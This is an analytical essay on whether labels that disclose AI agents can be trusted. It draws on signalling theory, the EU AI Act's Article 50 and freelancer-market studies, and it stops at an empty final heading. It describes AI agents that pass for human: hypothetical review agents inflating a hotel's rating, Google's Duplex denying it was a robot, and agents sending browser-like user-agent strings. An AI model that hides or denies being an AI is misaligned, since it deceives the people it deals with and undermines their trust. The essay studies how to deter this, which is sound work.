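# Costly signals and the credibility of AI agent disclosure

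## What an AI label claims, and who gains from lying

AI agent disclosure is the practice of telling people that an account, message or request comes from an AI system rather than a person. Some laws require it. Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act obliges suppliers of chatbots, AI agents, voice assistants and avatars to build them so that people know they are dealing with an AI (summarised in DLA Piper, 2026). Platforms also have their own rules. In March 2026, Reddit announced an "App" label for the automated accounts it permits, under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (quoted in PPC Land, 2026).

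Disclosure rules work for participants who are willing to follow them. Others gain more by lying, and a label is a few characters of text that anyone can add or leave off. Economists and biologists have long studied this problem as signalling. Their central idea is the costly signal, an act that observers believe because liars would lose more by faking it than they would gain from the lie. Much of the dispute over AI disclosure is about whether any label, credential, test or charge can be a costly signal online.

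### Agents, operators and the places they share with people

A mixed space is an online place where both people and AI agents take part. Forums, marketplaces and dating apps are obvious examples, but an ordinary website becomes one as soon as some of its visitors are software.

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts online with little step-by-step human direction. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents. To be included, a system had to work with minimal oversight, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into parts, change things in its surroundings rather than only converse, and handle loosely specified instructions. In practice, it had to take at least three steps in a row without help, such as running a search or submitting a form, and be able to alter files or data on a computer. A program that opens an account, writes a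 hotel review and submits it qualifies, but a chatbot that drafts the review for someone to copy out and post does not.

European law draws a similar line. As the law firm Gleiss Lutz reads the European Commission's guidelines on Article 50, a support worker who uses AI to prepare replies does not have to tell the customer if a human sent that particular reply after actually reviewing it, not just having the chance to.

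Each agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and gains from what it does. Any motive to lie is the operator's, since the software has no stake in a hotel's rating. But the law does not always put the duty to disclose on the operator. Article 50(1) binds the provider, which the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. If a hotel owner rents an agent from a software company, the owner is the operator and the company is the provider. The company must build in the notice, but any reason to hide it lies with the hotel owner.

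Disclosure covers any statement or mark telling others that an account, message or request comes from an AI, such as a tag beside the account name on a forum reply, a badge or closing sentence on a shop review, or a line in a dating profile's biography. An undisclosed agent passes for a human or lets others assume that it is one. Operators of dating profiles, for example, might prefer not to disclose because they earn when a lonely person keeps paying for messages or sends money, and few people would do either for a profile marked as software.

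A web request is a less familiar case because usually no human reads it. Each time a browser requests a page, it sends a short text called the user-agent string, which names the browser, but any program can send any string. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) found that in June 2026 automated visitors gave their browser as Chrome 78.6% of the time, compared with 68.3% for people. Six of the 30 agents in the index use Chrome-like strings and connect from home or local addresses, so they look like ordinary visitors to a website.

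An agent's failure to disclose that it is an AI is not necessarily fraud. Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser carries out tasks for its user, argues that an assistant fetching a page for someone is no different from a human assistant doing so. Amazon disagreed and, according to Staufer and colleagues, threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. In such a case, a real shopper wants to buy something, but the shop still wants to know whether an agent is acting for them.

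### How much of the web is automated

More than half the traffic reaching sites on Cloudflare's network is now automated, and AI agents are the fastest-growing part of it, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (30 September 2026). Cloudflare filters and speeds up traffic between websites and their visitors for more than a fifth of the web, so few organisations see more web traffic.

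The figure counts requests, not accounts, people or time spent. Cloudflare Radar's public dashboard, *Traffic Worldwide*, compares bots with humans by their share of requests for web pages, leaving out images, scripts and other files. TechnologyChecker, also using Cloudflare data, put the bot share of all requests at 35.5% for the third quarter of 2026. The two shares probably differ because a person's browser fetches dozens of files along with each page, while many crawlers (programs that copy pages in bulk for search engines or AI training) fetch only the page.

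The sorting is also an estimate. Cloudflare scores each request from 1 to 99 and, according to its *Bot classes*, counts anything below 30 as a bot and the rest as human. On 24 September 2026, the bot share of all requests jumped about two percentage points in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects that the classification changed, since visitors in unrelated countries do not all change their habits on the same day.

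Most of this automation does not involve impersonating anyone. Thubron (2026), in *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet*, repeats an example from Cloudflare's chief executive in which a person shopping for a camera might visit five websites, while an agent shopping for them might visit 5,000. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) reports 2025 data from the security firm HUMAN Security in which agents carrying out browser-style tasks made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, and crawlers and scrapers made up nearly all the rest. But the agents' share is rising steeply, and the same firm measured growth of 7,851% in a year, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*.

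Counts of fake participants are harder to find. MediaPost reports that Reddit removes about 100,000 bot accounts a day, but that figure includes only the accounts Reddit caught.

### A forum of 1,000 accounts

Nobody knows how many accounts agents run on a real site, so this example uses a hypothetical forum where members review hotels, restaurants and shops. People run 800 of its 1,000 accounts, and agents run the other 200. Readers see a name, a star rating and some text, but not whether a person or an agent runs the account.

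Some of the 200 agents are harmless, such as those that post opening hours or translate reviews. Others work for someone with an interest in the ratings. Suppose 40 people have given a hotel an average of 3.0 stars, and ten agents working for its owner then give it five stars each, which raises the average to 3.4. If the ten agents carry a label, the forum can leave them out and the average returns to 3.0. The owner therefore gains 0.4 stars by having the agents pose as human.

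### Three claims that people confuse

Arguments about disclosure often run together three different claims, each with its own kind of liar.

Hardly anyone on the forum gains by falsely saying "I am an AI." A human reviewer who did so would lose the weight that readers give to a human opinion. The hotel owner's agents lose by admitting that they are AIs. Readers can therefore usually believe the statement, for much the same reason that a court gives weight to an admission that damages the person making it. There are exceptions, such as a human caller who poses as a bot to escape blame.

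Falsely claiming to be a person can be advantageous in most places where people trust people, such as reviews, dating profiles and political arguments. Legitimate businesses can benefit too. Google's Duplex, a telephone assistant that books tables and appointments, said "um" and "uh" to sound natural. *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021), a proposal from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), recounts that when the *New York Times* tested Duplex in 2019, it claimed Irish heritage and denied being a robot. Usually, though, the lie doesn't have to be stated, because on a forum built for people, readers take an account with no label to be a person's.

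The claim is also ambiguous, because an account can have a person behind it without a person writing its posts. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said its human checks aim to "confirm there is a person behind the account, not who that person is", in the announcement quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). That distinction matters on a site whose members value anonymity, but every one of the forum's 200 agents also has somebody behind it. World, an identity company that scans irises to establish that its users are human, presents this as an advantage of its product. It argues that proof of a human should let that person's agents through as well, recognised as acting for someone and not blocked as bots, according to Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents*. A hotel owner with ten agents might benefit from this arrangement,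 unless the forum also limited how many agents each person could bring.

The statement *"I am run by this operator, which answers for me"* names an operator and accepts responsibility on its behalf, and a liar can fake either part. A scraper may pose as a well-known search engine's crawler because websites let that crawler in, or a rival may post rubbish in a competitor's name. Other liars give their true name but fake the responsibility, because the name belongs to a shell company that will be gone before anyone complains.

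Websites can use cryptography to verify an agent's identity. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs each web request it sends, and a site can check the signature against a key that OpenAI has published. At the end of 2025, it was the only one of the 30 agents in the index to do so. Only seven of the 30 published stable user-agent strings and network addresses, which give a site a weaker way to check. A shop can use a valid signature to confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but contracts and courts determine whether OpenAI or the customer who gave the instruction will pay for any damage.

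These claims can be made separately. A bot can disclose that it is an AI without identifying its operator, and a person can prove they are human without giving a name. Rules often combine the claims anyway. The Stanford proposal would require every autonomous AI to produce, on request, a cryptographic token that marks it as artificial and identifies the product. Systems that learn as they operate would also have to provide a record of their ownership and training. The proposal thus combines "I am an AI" with much of "I am run by this operator". This could help cheated customers, who can do little with a label that names no owner. It may also discourage honest disclosure, because an operator willing to admit to using an AI may be much less willing to be traceable.

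### The silent account

Suppose that operators label 120 of the forum's 200 agents and leave the other 80 unlabeled. A reader who sees a label can be nearly certain that the account is an agent. Of the 880 accounts without a label, 80 are agents, so the chance that any one of them is an agent is 1 in 11. If no agents were labeled, the chance would be 1 in 5. The honest operators have made all the unlabeled accounts look safer, including the 80 hidden agents. Those 80 are not a random sample of the 200. The operator of the agent that posts opening hours has little to lose from a label, so that agent is likely to be among the 120, and the hotel owner's ten agents are likely to be among the 80.

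Missing labels are also common. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure to users or third parties for 21 of the 30 agents in their index. They read public documentation and did not test the products, so some of the 21 may disclose without documenting it. Others may have changed since the index closed in December 2025, before the Commission issued its guidelines. Even so, an unlabelled account may belong to a person, to an operator hiding the use of an agent, or to an operator who never thought about disclosure because the product adds no label. Business platforms in the index mostly leave disclosure to the customer, who is the operator.

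Asking an account whether it is an AI does not help much. Under the Stanford rule, an honest agent produces its token when challenged. A human has no token and a dishonest agent produces none, so the challenge does not distinguish them. The forgery risk raised in the proposal is that people might fake the token to pass as bots. Strong cryptography would make that difficult, but it would not stop an operator from leaving the token out.

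### Six ways to deal with it

Six approaches try to make silence, or a false claim to be human, harder to get away with. They go after different claims.

Compulsory disclosure tries to make saying "I am an AI" the better option by fining or banning operators who hide their agents. Proof of personhood shifts the burden onto humans, who obtain a personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a real person. Each issuer gives a person only one credential, and it does not reveal who they are. Signed agents carry an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement about who or what is acting. Others can check it, so they can distinguish an honest operator's agents from everyone else's.

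CAPTCHAs, which guard many login and sign-up pages, are puzzles that people are supposed to pass and machines to fail. Behavioural detection uses an account's activity to infer that it is automated. It doesn't need the account's cooperation, but it produces false positives, humans wrongly classed as bots. Requiring a fee, a deposit or computing work for each account or action burdens users whether or not they are human. The burden is greatest for a Sybil attack, in which one party opens many accounts to pose as many users.

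## What makes a claim credible in signalling theory

All six approaches try to make it costly to pass for human. The economist Michael Spence worked out how costly a false claim must be for honest claims to be credible. He was writing about job applicants, but his condition applies to forum accounts with little change.

### Spence's condition

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who cannot see how productive applicants are before hiring them. Group I workers are worth 1 to the employer and Group II workers are worth 2. Both groups can buy education, which in this example makes nobody more productive. Counting effort as well as money, y units of education cost a Group I worker y and a Group II worker only y/2.

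Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A worker then buys either exactly y* or nothing, because any other amount adds cost without adding pay. A Group I worker who buys y* is left with 2 − y*, which is less than the 1 they would get without education if y* is above 1. A Group II worker who buys y* is left with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. So with any threshold between 1 and 2, only Group II workers buy education. The employer finds that every educated worker is worth 2 and has no reason to change the rule. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which the types act differently and observers can tell them apart.

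On the review forum, the prize is for readers to take an account for human. Let G_h be what a person gains from that, and G_b what an operator gains for each agent that readers take for a person. If the signal costs them C_h and C_b, separation requires

C_h ≤ G_h and C_b > G_b.

In other words, people must find the signal worth sending and operators must find it not worth faking.

Suppose being believed is worth $2 to an ordinary reviewer and $5 per agent to the hotel owner. The forum requires a task made up of units, each of which costs a reviewer 50 cents' worth of time and the owner $2. Two units would not deter the owner, who would pay $4 to gain $5, but three would, because they cost $6. Three units would cost the reviewer only $1.50. If better software cut the owner's cost to $1 a unit, the forum would have to require more than five units to deter the owner, but reviewers would give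 up after four, so no number of units would work. Because the owner gains two and a half times as much as the reviewer from being believed, the task can only work if the owner's cost per unit is more than two and a half times the reviewer's.

The signal also has to be available in suitable amounts. If Spence's workers can buy only one or three units of education, one unit is too little to deter Group I, and three cost Group II more than the pay rise. A website that can ask only for a ticked box or a passport scan may have the same problem.

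A signal that sorts perfectly can still leave everyone worse off. If Spence's two groups are the same size and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, Group I gets 1 and Group II gets 2 minus an education cost of more than 0.5, so both groups lose. Raising the education threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 increases that cost without improving the sorting. In another equilibrium, everybody buys a little education because employers think badly of anyone without it, and employers learn nothing from it about who is productive. An online badge could end up this way too, if every agent held one and people felt they had to have one as well.

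The cost of faking needed to keep a signal credible can also change. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) applies Spence's condition to goods sold as human-made. A certificate is credible only if the price premium for these goods is higher than the cost of certifying a genuine one and lower than the cost of passing off an AI-made one. As AI output spreads, buyers pay more for human-made goods, so a certificate that was once too expensive to fake can become worth faking even if the forger's costs don't fall.

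### When the signal costs everyone the same

In Spence's model, a worker from either group would earn 1 more by looking productive, and only the cost of education differs between the groups. Spence shows that if that cost were the same too, employers could never learn anything about productivity from education.

A signal can be credible even if it costs every signaller the same, provided that honest signallers gain more from it. The standard example in biology is chicks begging for food. Calling loudly may attract predators, and the danger is much the same for a hungry chick as for a full one, but the food is worth more to the hungry chick. Above a certain level of risk, calling is worthwhile only for the hungry chick. Honest signalling must be costly in this case, because the hungry chick faces the same danger that keeps the full one quiet. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem,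 too many solutions*, point out that this conclusion holds only if the cost of begging does not depend on the chick's condition.

The same reasoning lies behind fees and deposits. A flat charge screens out agents if it is more than an operator gains from an account but no more than a person does. It would work against a spammer who earns a fraction of a cent from each account, but not against the hotel owner, because a charge above $5 would also drive away reviewers who gain only $2.

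### Honest signals can be cheap

Biologists have disagreed for decades about how much an honest signal has to cost. In 1975 the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that peahens can trust a peacock's tail because a weak male could not survive the burden. Alan Grafen's 1990 mathematical model seemed to prove Zahavi right. But Grafen assumed that a bigger tail costs a weak male more than a strong one, and in his model signals are honest because of that difference, not because they are wasteful. The critical review *The Handicap Principle* traces how biologists came to treat the two ideas as one.

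*Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) shows that an honest signal need not cost anything. In its simplest model, an animal can advertise any quality up to its true one for free, but dies if it advertises more. Every animal then advertises its true quality at no cost, deterred from exaggerating by a penalty that none of them incurs. Less drastic penalties have nearly the same effect, provided they rise steeply just above the animal's true quality.

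Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) generalised the result in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. In their model, the cost of a signal to honest signallers has no effect on whether honesty lasts. The signal can cost them nothing or even benefit them. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* reports a test of the rival theories on human players, which found that honesty depends on trade-offs that differ between high-quality and low-quality senders.

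The trouble a human check causes people is therefore not what makes it work. A check that takes a person one second and costs an operator $10 is a better signal than one that takes each of them an hour.

Lachmann and colleagues also explain why some animals nonetheless use costly signals. Male sparrows have a black bib whose size indicates how well they fight. The feathers take almost no resources to grow, but other sparrows can check the claim by picking a fight, and they attack birds whose bibs are too large for their fighting ability. A peahen cannot check a male's genes when she chooses him, because she learns about them only much later, from how her chicks turn out. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expect cost-free signals where the two sides want the same thing or the receiver can check the claim, and costly signals in other cases.

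An AI label backed by fines works like the sparrow's bib. It takes no effort to display, and its credibility depends on somebody catching the operators who leave it off. CAPTCHAs are closer to the peacock's tail, because their credibility is supposed to come from the difficulty of producing the answer.

When signals are kept honest by punishing liars, others sometimes misread an honest signal and punish its sender. Sparrows with poor eyesight, for example, would start needless fights. The online equivalent is a false positive. When signals are kept honest by being costly to produce, senders keep looking for easier ways to produce them and may eventually find one. Cheats can't reduce a punishment imposed by others in this way.

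### Claims that cost nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it costs nothing, whether it is true or false, and nobody can check it or hold the sender to it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such messages can still inform people if the sender's interests are close enough to the receiver's.

Suppose a reviewer knows how good a hotel is on a scale from 0 to 1, and readers think every value equally likely. The reviewer wants readers to rate the hotel 0.1 higher than it deserves. Readers would not believe an exact score, because they would expect the reviewer to inflate it. But the reviewer can credibly call hotels below 0.3 "poor" and the rest "good". Readers then guess the middle of each range, 0.15 for a poor hotel and 0.65 for a good one. If the hotel is exactly 0.3, the reviewer wants readers to guess 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses, so neither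 label serves the reviewer better. If the reviewer wants to add 0.25 or more, no such cutoff exists and readers learn nothing from the review.

A hotel owner wants five-star reviews whatever the hotel is like, so readers should ignore anything the owner's agents write once they know whose agents they are. The statement "I am human" lacks credibility for a similar reason, because people and hidden agents both want readers to believe it. If adding it to a profile made readers more trusting, every hidden agent would add it too, until it no longer had that effect.

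"I am an AI" is just as easy to say, but hardly anyone has a reason to say it falsely. The difficulty is getting the operators of hidden agents to say it at all, and whether they do depends partly on how badly readers treat accounts labelled as AI.

### What readers can infer from silence

Most accounts make no claim either way, so readers have to interpret their silence. In separate 1981 articles, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered sellers who can prove a claim and cannot forge the proof, but can choose to say nothing. Suppose five hotels each have a different official inspection score from 1 to 5. Guests who see no score might assume the average, 3, so the owners of the hotels that scored 4 and 5 publish. The silent hotels now average 2, which gives the owner of the 3 a reason to publish, and then the owner of the 2. Only the worst hotel stays silent, and guests can infer that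 it scored 1.

Guests can assume the worst about a hotel that doesn't disclose its inspection score only if proof is cheap and they know that every hotel has a score. If some hotels have never been inspected, a silent owner may have nothing to show.

On the forum of 800 people and 200 agents, the result depends on whether agents label themselves or people obtain proof that they are human. The table shows how many of the silent accounts are agents in each case.

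| Share of the group that takes part | Agents among accounts with no AI label | Agents among accounts with no proof of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Half | 100 of 900 (11.1%) | 200 of 600 (33.3%) |
| 90% | 20 of 820 (2.4%) | 200 of 280 (71.4%) |
| All | 0 of 800 (0%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |

At 90% compliance with a labelling rule, 97.6% of those without a label are human. Hiding is therefore worth most to the last few operators who refuse to comply, because their agents can pass as human more easily than if nobody complied.

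As more people obtain proof of humanity, lacking it looks worse, which pushes the remaining people to obtain it too, much as Grossman and Milgrom describe. But this pressure falls on people, some of whom may be unable to get the proof or unwilling to trust whoever issues it. At 90% take-up, 80 of the 280 accounts without proof belong to people, and a reader who knows these figures would give each of the 280 a 71% chance of being an agent. The calculation also assumes that no agent has proof. If operators can obtain it for their agents, readers will be most easily fooled by accounts with proof, because they trust those accounts most.

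If 90% of agents carry labels and 90% of people hold proofs, 20 agents and 80 people remain silent. A silent account still has a 20% chance of being an agent, but the number of accounts in doubt has fallen from 1,000 to 100. Readers on a real forum could not calculate any of these percentages, because they would not know how many agents there were at the start or how many had complied.

### How tailored job applications lost their value

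A separating equilibrium can collapse if the signal becomes easy to fake, even when the rules stay the same. Economists have observed this on Freelancer.com, where employers post small remote jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. They used a language model to score proposals on nine questions. Five were about whether the writer had engaged with the particular job, and four were about general matters such as grammar and relevant experience. A near-copy of another proposal by the same freelancer scored zero on the first five.

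Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher for tailoring improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to reward tailoring, because freelancers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it more and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Galdin and Silbert attribute this to able freelancers finding the effort easier than weak ones did. Although freelancers took only 1.47 minutes on average from opening the job post to applying, that was enough to separate the able from the weak, as Lachmann and colleagues' argument would suggest.

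In April 2023 Freelancer.com gave its paying members a tool that writes a tailored proposal at the press of a button. In the last months of the data, from late March 2024, proposals written with the tool averaged 11.9 points out of 18, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score was now worth $14.85, and a higher score no longer predicted that the freelancer would do the job well. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer were less tailored.

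Galdin and Silbert also simulate a market in which written proposals reveal nothing. They estimate that employers there would hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. In the real market, proposals kept more than half of their dollar value, so the actual shift in hiring may have been smaller.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million bids for PHP programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023, the months around the cover-letter tool's launch. Only freelancers on the more expensive membership plans could use the tool, and employers could not see who had used it. The study measured tailoring by how far the words of a letter overlapped with those of the job post. A comparison of freelancers with and without access showed that access made letters more tailored, especially for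 those who had written the most generic letters before.

According to the November 2026 version of the paper, the link between tailored letters and callbacks (private chats started by the employer) weakened by 52% after the launch, and the link with job offers disappeared. The drop came within a month and lasted for the rest of the period. The link with callbacks weakened by 51% among employers who had hired on the site before and by 28.5% among newcomers, so experience of the old market seems to have made employers quicker to distrust the letters.

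Freelancers who did not use the tool also lost out, as the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36% for their letters, compared with 70% for letters written with the tool. Some of them may have been using ChatGPT instead, so the 36% does not cleanly measure the effect on people who wrote every word themselves. But an employer who cannot tell the two kinds of letter apart has to discount both to some degree. Long, specific hotel reviews have probably lost value in the same way, because they used to be a sign that the writer had stayed there and cared enough to write.

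Employers turned to evidence that a language model cannot write. The link between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score, which is based on past jobs and reviews on the site, grew 22% stronger. That favours established freelancers over newcomers, who have no record. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, but they followed the market for only five months after the tool launched. They also had to assume that the effects of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month before the tool, had already settled.

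### What honest people then have to spend

The freelancers' letters became less informative. Where a signal still works after it becomes easier to imitate, honest people may have to put more into it. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models strong and weak candidates who submit written work to an evaluator. AI reduces the effort both need, but it saves the weak candidates more, so the gap between them narrows.

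Suppose a candidate gains $10 by passing for strong, and each unit of quality in a letter written without AI costs a weak candidate $2 and a strong one $1. A letter with five units costs a weak candidate the full $10, so faking isn't worthwhile, while a strong candidate pays $5. Now suppose AI cuts the cost per unit to 50 cents for the weak candidate and 40 cents for the strong one. A letter now needs 20 units to make faking cost $10, and the strong candidate pays $8 for them. The evaluator can still tell who is strong, but the strong candidate pays $3 more than before, even though each unit of quality has become much cheaper for everybody.

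Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, reach a similar result for people early in their careers who can buy AI output and hand it in as their own. Purchases by weaker workers raise the standard that stronger ones have to meet, so the ablest work harder than they did before AI, unless AI output is very cheap. As its price approaches zero, no one gains from standing out. The paper also models watermarking, as employers paying only for work that is provably the worker's own. This removes the reason to buy AI output to look more able, but it can leave workers better or worse off, even though the model assumes a perfect watermark.

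Vaccari's candidates can also use what he calls hard evidence, a signal that AI does little to help with, such as a supervised work trial. Strong candidates have a bigger cost advantage in it than in writing. Suppose each unit of the trial costs a weak candidate $1 and a strong one 30 cents. Ten units make faking cost $10, and the strong candidate pays $3, less than for any kind of writing. If the evaluator can supervise only four units, the letter has to supply the other $6 of deterrence, and the strong candidate pays $1.20 for the trial and $4.80 for the letter, or $6 in all.

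Hard evidence is guaranteed to separate strong candidates from weak ones only if there is enough of it that faking costs at least as much as the faker would gain. With less, both may submit identical work. This can happen when an AI company charges a membership fee. Weak candidates save more by using AI, so they find the fee worth paying for a modest letter, while strong candidates still write by hand. Up to a point, each further improvement then costs the weak candidate less than the strong one. To stand out, a strong candidate must write a far better letter, and the extra effort may outweigh the benefit of being recognized.

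A small increase in verification can leave the evaluator knowing less. In Vaccari's model, an outside rule requiring longer trials can lead the AI company to stop selling to strong candidates, whose work had set them apart, and sell instead to weak ones, who then blend in with the strong. The company cannot do this if the trial is long enough to deter imitation by itself. The equivalent on a review forum would be a task that, even with the best AI available, costs an operator more than a fake reviewer is worth, but that ordinary reviewers would still be willing to do.

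## The case for compulsory disclosure backed by penalties

Compulsory disclosure, like the sparrow's bib, relies on cheats being punished. Its supporters therefore have to show that penalties can outweigh what operators gain by not disclosing.

### Counterfeit people

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made the most severe version of this case. In a May 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, he called AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and asked governments to outlaw them. Besides the harm to individual victims, he worried that if anyone could produce convincing fake people at will, this could undermine people's ability to judge one another's claims and to rely on contracts, which work only if there is somebody to hold to them. Forged banknotes do similar damage, because shopkeepers who have been cheated a few times start refusing good notes too.

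Dennett said in an interview quoted on jmason.ie (2026) that a ban "won't be perfect," but he thought it would help if the penalties were as stiff as those for counterfeiting money. According to Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he also wanted "horrific penalties" for anyone who disables the watermarks that identify AI output, and liability for AI makers for any misuse of their products.

The proposal that Stanford HAI published in 2021 opens with a modest example. A debtor on the phone to an unpleasant debt collector might be less angry after learning that the collector is a bot with a fixed list of options. People are poor at spotting bots and readily see intentions even in mountains and cars, but they adjust well once they know for certain that they are talking to a machine. The Stanford group therefore wanted everyone to be able to find out, by asking, whether they were dealing with a bot.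 It left open whether to exempt some systems, such as a crisis counsellor that can only help people who believe it is human.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give reasons closer to Stanford's than to Dennett's. The Commission wants to reduce large-scale impersonation, fraud and manipulation. It also wants people to decide for themselves how far to trust a system and not rely on it too heavily. Unlike Dennett, it does not object to an AI that sounds human, as long as people know what it is.

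### Who must disclose under Article 50

Article 50 puts two duties on providers and two on deployers, the AI Act's term for those who use an AI system under their own authority for anything beyond personal purposes. Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, and must put a machine-readable mark on the audio, images, video and text that their systems generate. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. They must also label deep fakes and AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

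These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, except that generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. The guidelines the Commission published on 20 July are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

A provider's system must tell people it is an AI no later than the first interaction. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as AI companions and financial advice. A line in the terms and conditions does not count, and neither does calling the system an "assistant". The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is or seems likely to be confused about it.

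Providers can skip the notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they were interacting with an AI. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers meets this standard, as do the characters in a single-player video game, but a help-desk chatbot open to the public does not. A review forum clearly fails, since its readers expect the reviewers to be people.

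Agents have to disclose more than chatbots do. The European Commission says an agent must reveal that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, for example when it makes a booking or negotiates a contract. When a provider cannot know in advance whom an agent will deal with, which is often the case, the provider must design the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. The Commission lists bots on social networks among the systems covered.

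People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers, even if they make deep fakes of others and post them on social media. Anyone who regularly earns money from the activity loses this exemption. The provider's duties apply either way. Platforms that only carry other people's AI content are not deployers. The Commission "strongly encouraged" them to preserve labels and help users detect AI content, but Article 50 does not require this.

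The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €300 million, and one with €2 million risks at most €60,000. National authorities handle most enforcement, and Forkast warns that they may differ in how strictly they read the exception for obvious cases. The EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, so many of the best-known products will have a single supervisor. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain.

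### The hotel owner under European and Californian law

If the hotel owner rents the ten agents from a software company, the company must make them disclose both that they are AIs and that they act for the hotel. The second disclosure would hurt the owner more, because people tend to distrust a hotel's reviews of itself.

Article 50 itself requires very little of the owner. A hotel review is probably not text on a matter of public interest, so the deployer's duty to label does not cover it. EU consumer law separately forbids traders from posting false consumer reviews, whether people or software write them. An owner who builds the agents in-house probably becomes their provider, and in that case has the provider's duties too.

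California's bot law, in force since July 2019, applies to people who use bots. As Stanford HAI summarises it, the law forbids using a bot to intentionally mislead someone online in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. The hotel owner's scheme seems to fall under it. But the law does not cover deception for other purposes, or an agent that poses as human when its operator did not intend it to. American courts may also be shifting responsibility to users. According to Forkast, a federal appeals court recently treated an AI agent as a tool like a browser and held the user responsible for it.

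### Clicks, likes and star ratings

Much of what agents do online, such as clicking, buying, following and "liking", involves no conversation, and people may take the results for human opinion. In September 2025, while the rules were still being developed, *EU AI Act's transparency measures might not capture AI agents, researcher says* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported researcher Alan Chan's argument that Article 50 should cover these actions as well.

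In *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, Chan argued that Article 50's requirement for providers to mark AI outputs plausibly covers web requests and browser actions. Labelling these actions would serve the article's purpose by letting people tell an agent's likes from a person's, and it is practical because software can attach the label to the request as metadata. Chan also argued that labels must be verifiable, so that others can check who issued them and whether anybody has tampered with them. Article 50 requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", and Chan reasoned that a label anyone can forge is none of these.

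The European Commission rejected the first part of Chan's proposal. Its final guidelines treat web requests and browser actions as things people are not meant to perceive directly, so they need no mark. On verification, the Commission adopted a weaker version of what Chan proposed. Its example of good disclosure is an agent that reveals its AI identity verifiably "to the extent feasible", and it suggests the EU's digital identity wallets as one way to do so.

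On the forum, this means that the provider has to mark the text of an agent's review but probably not its star rating, because the Commission also exempts very short outputs such as single words and symbols. Ten five-star ratings without text would raise the hotel's average just as much as ten with reviews. Article 50 doesn't help a shop tell whether its requests come from an agent either, so the shop has to rely on agents' makers choosing to sign those requests.

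### When hiding pays

A law changes an operator's behaviour only if hiding becomes a bad bet. Let d be what an operator earns from a labelled agent and h what the same agent earns when readers take it for human. The chance of somebody catching a hidden agent is p. If that happens, the agent earns nothing and the operator pays a penalty F. Hiding then brings in (1 − p)h − pF on average, and the operator does at least as well by disclosing when

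d ≥ (1 − p)h − pF, which is the same as p ≥ (h − d) / (h + F).

The main advantage of compulsory disclosure over detection alone is that penalties can make up for poor detection. Suppose a labelled agent earns $1 and a hidden one earns $3. Without a penalty, the forum must catch two-thirds of hidden agents for labelling to be as profitable as hiding. With a $5 penalty it must catch a quarter, and with a $37 penalty, one in twenty.

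The trade-off has a limit, because the forum will sometimes mistake a human for an undeclared agent. *The Labeler as Mechanism Design* (astral100, 2026) raises this problem for Bluesky, a social network where independent services can attach labels to accounts. Under the scheme it describes, an agent that fails to declare itself gets a warning label that expires after seven days, which is hardly a deterrent. A harsher penalty would also fall on every human who is labelled by mistake.

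The post proposes rewarding honest agents instead, for example with a badge or a place in curated feeds, which would raise d in the formula. But if the forum catches only one hidden agent in ten and imposes no penalty, a labelled agent would have to earn $2.70 for disclosure to be worthwhile, almost as much as an agent that passes for human.

### Platforms that demote unlabelled accounts

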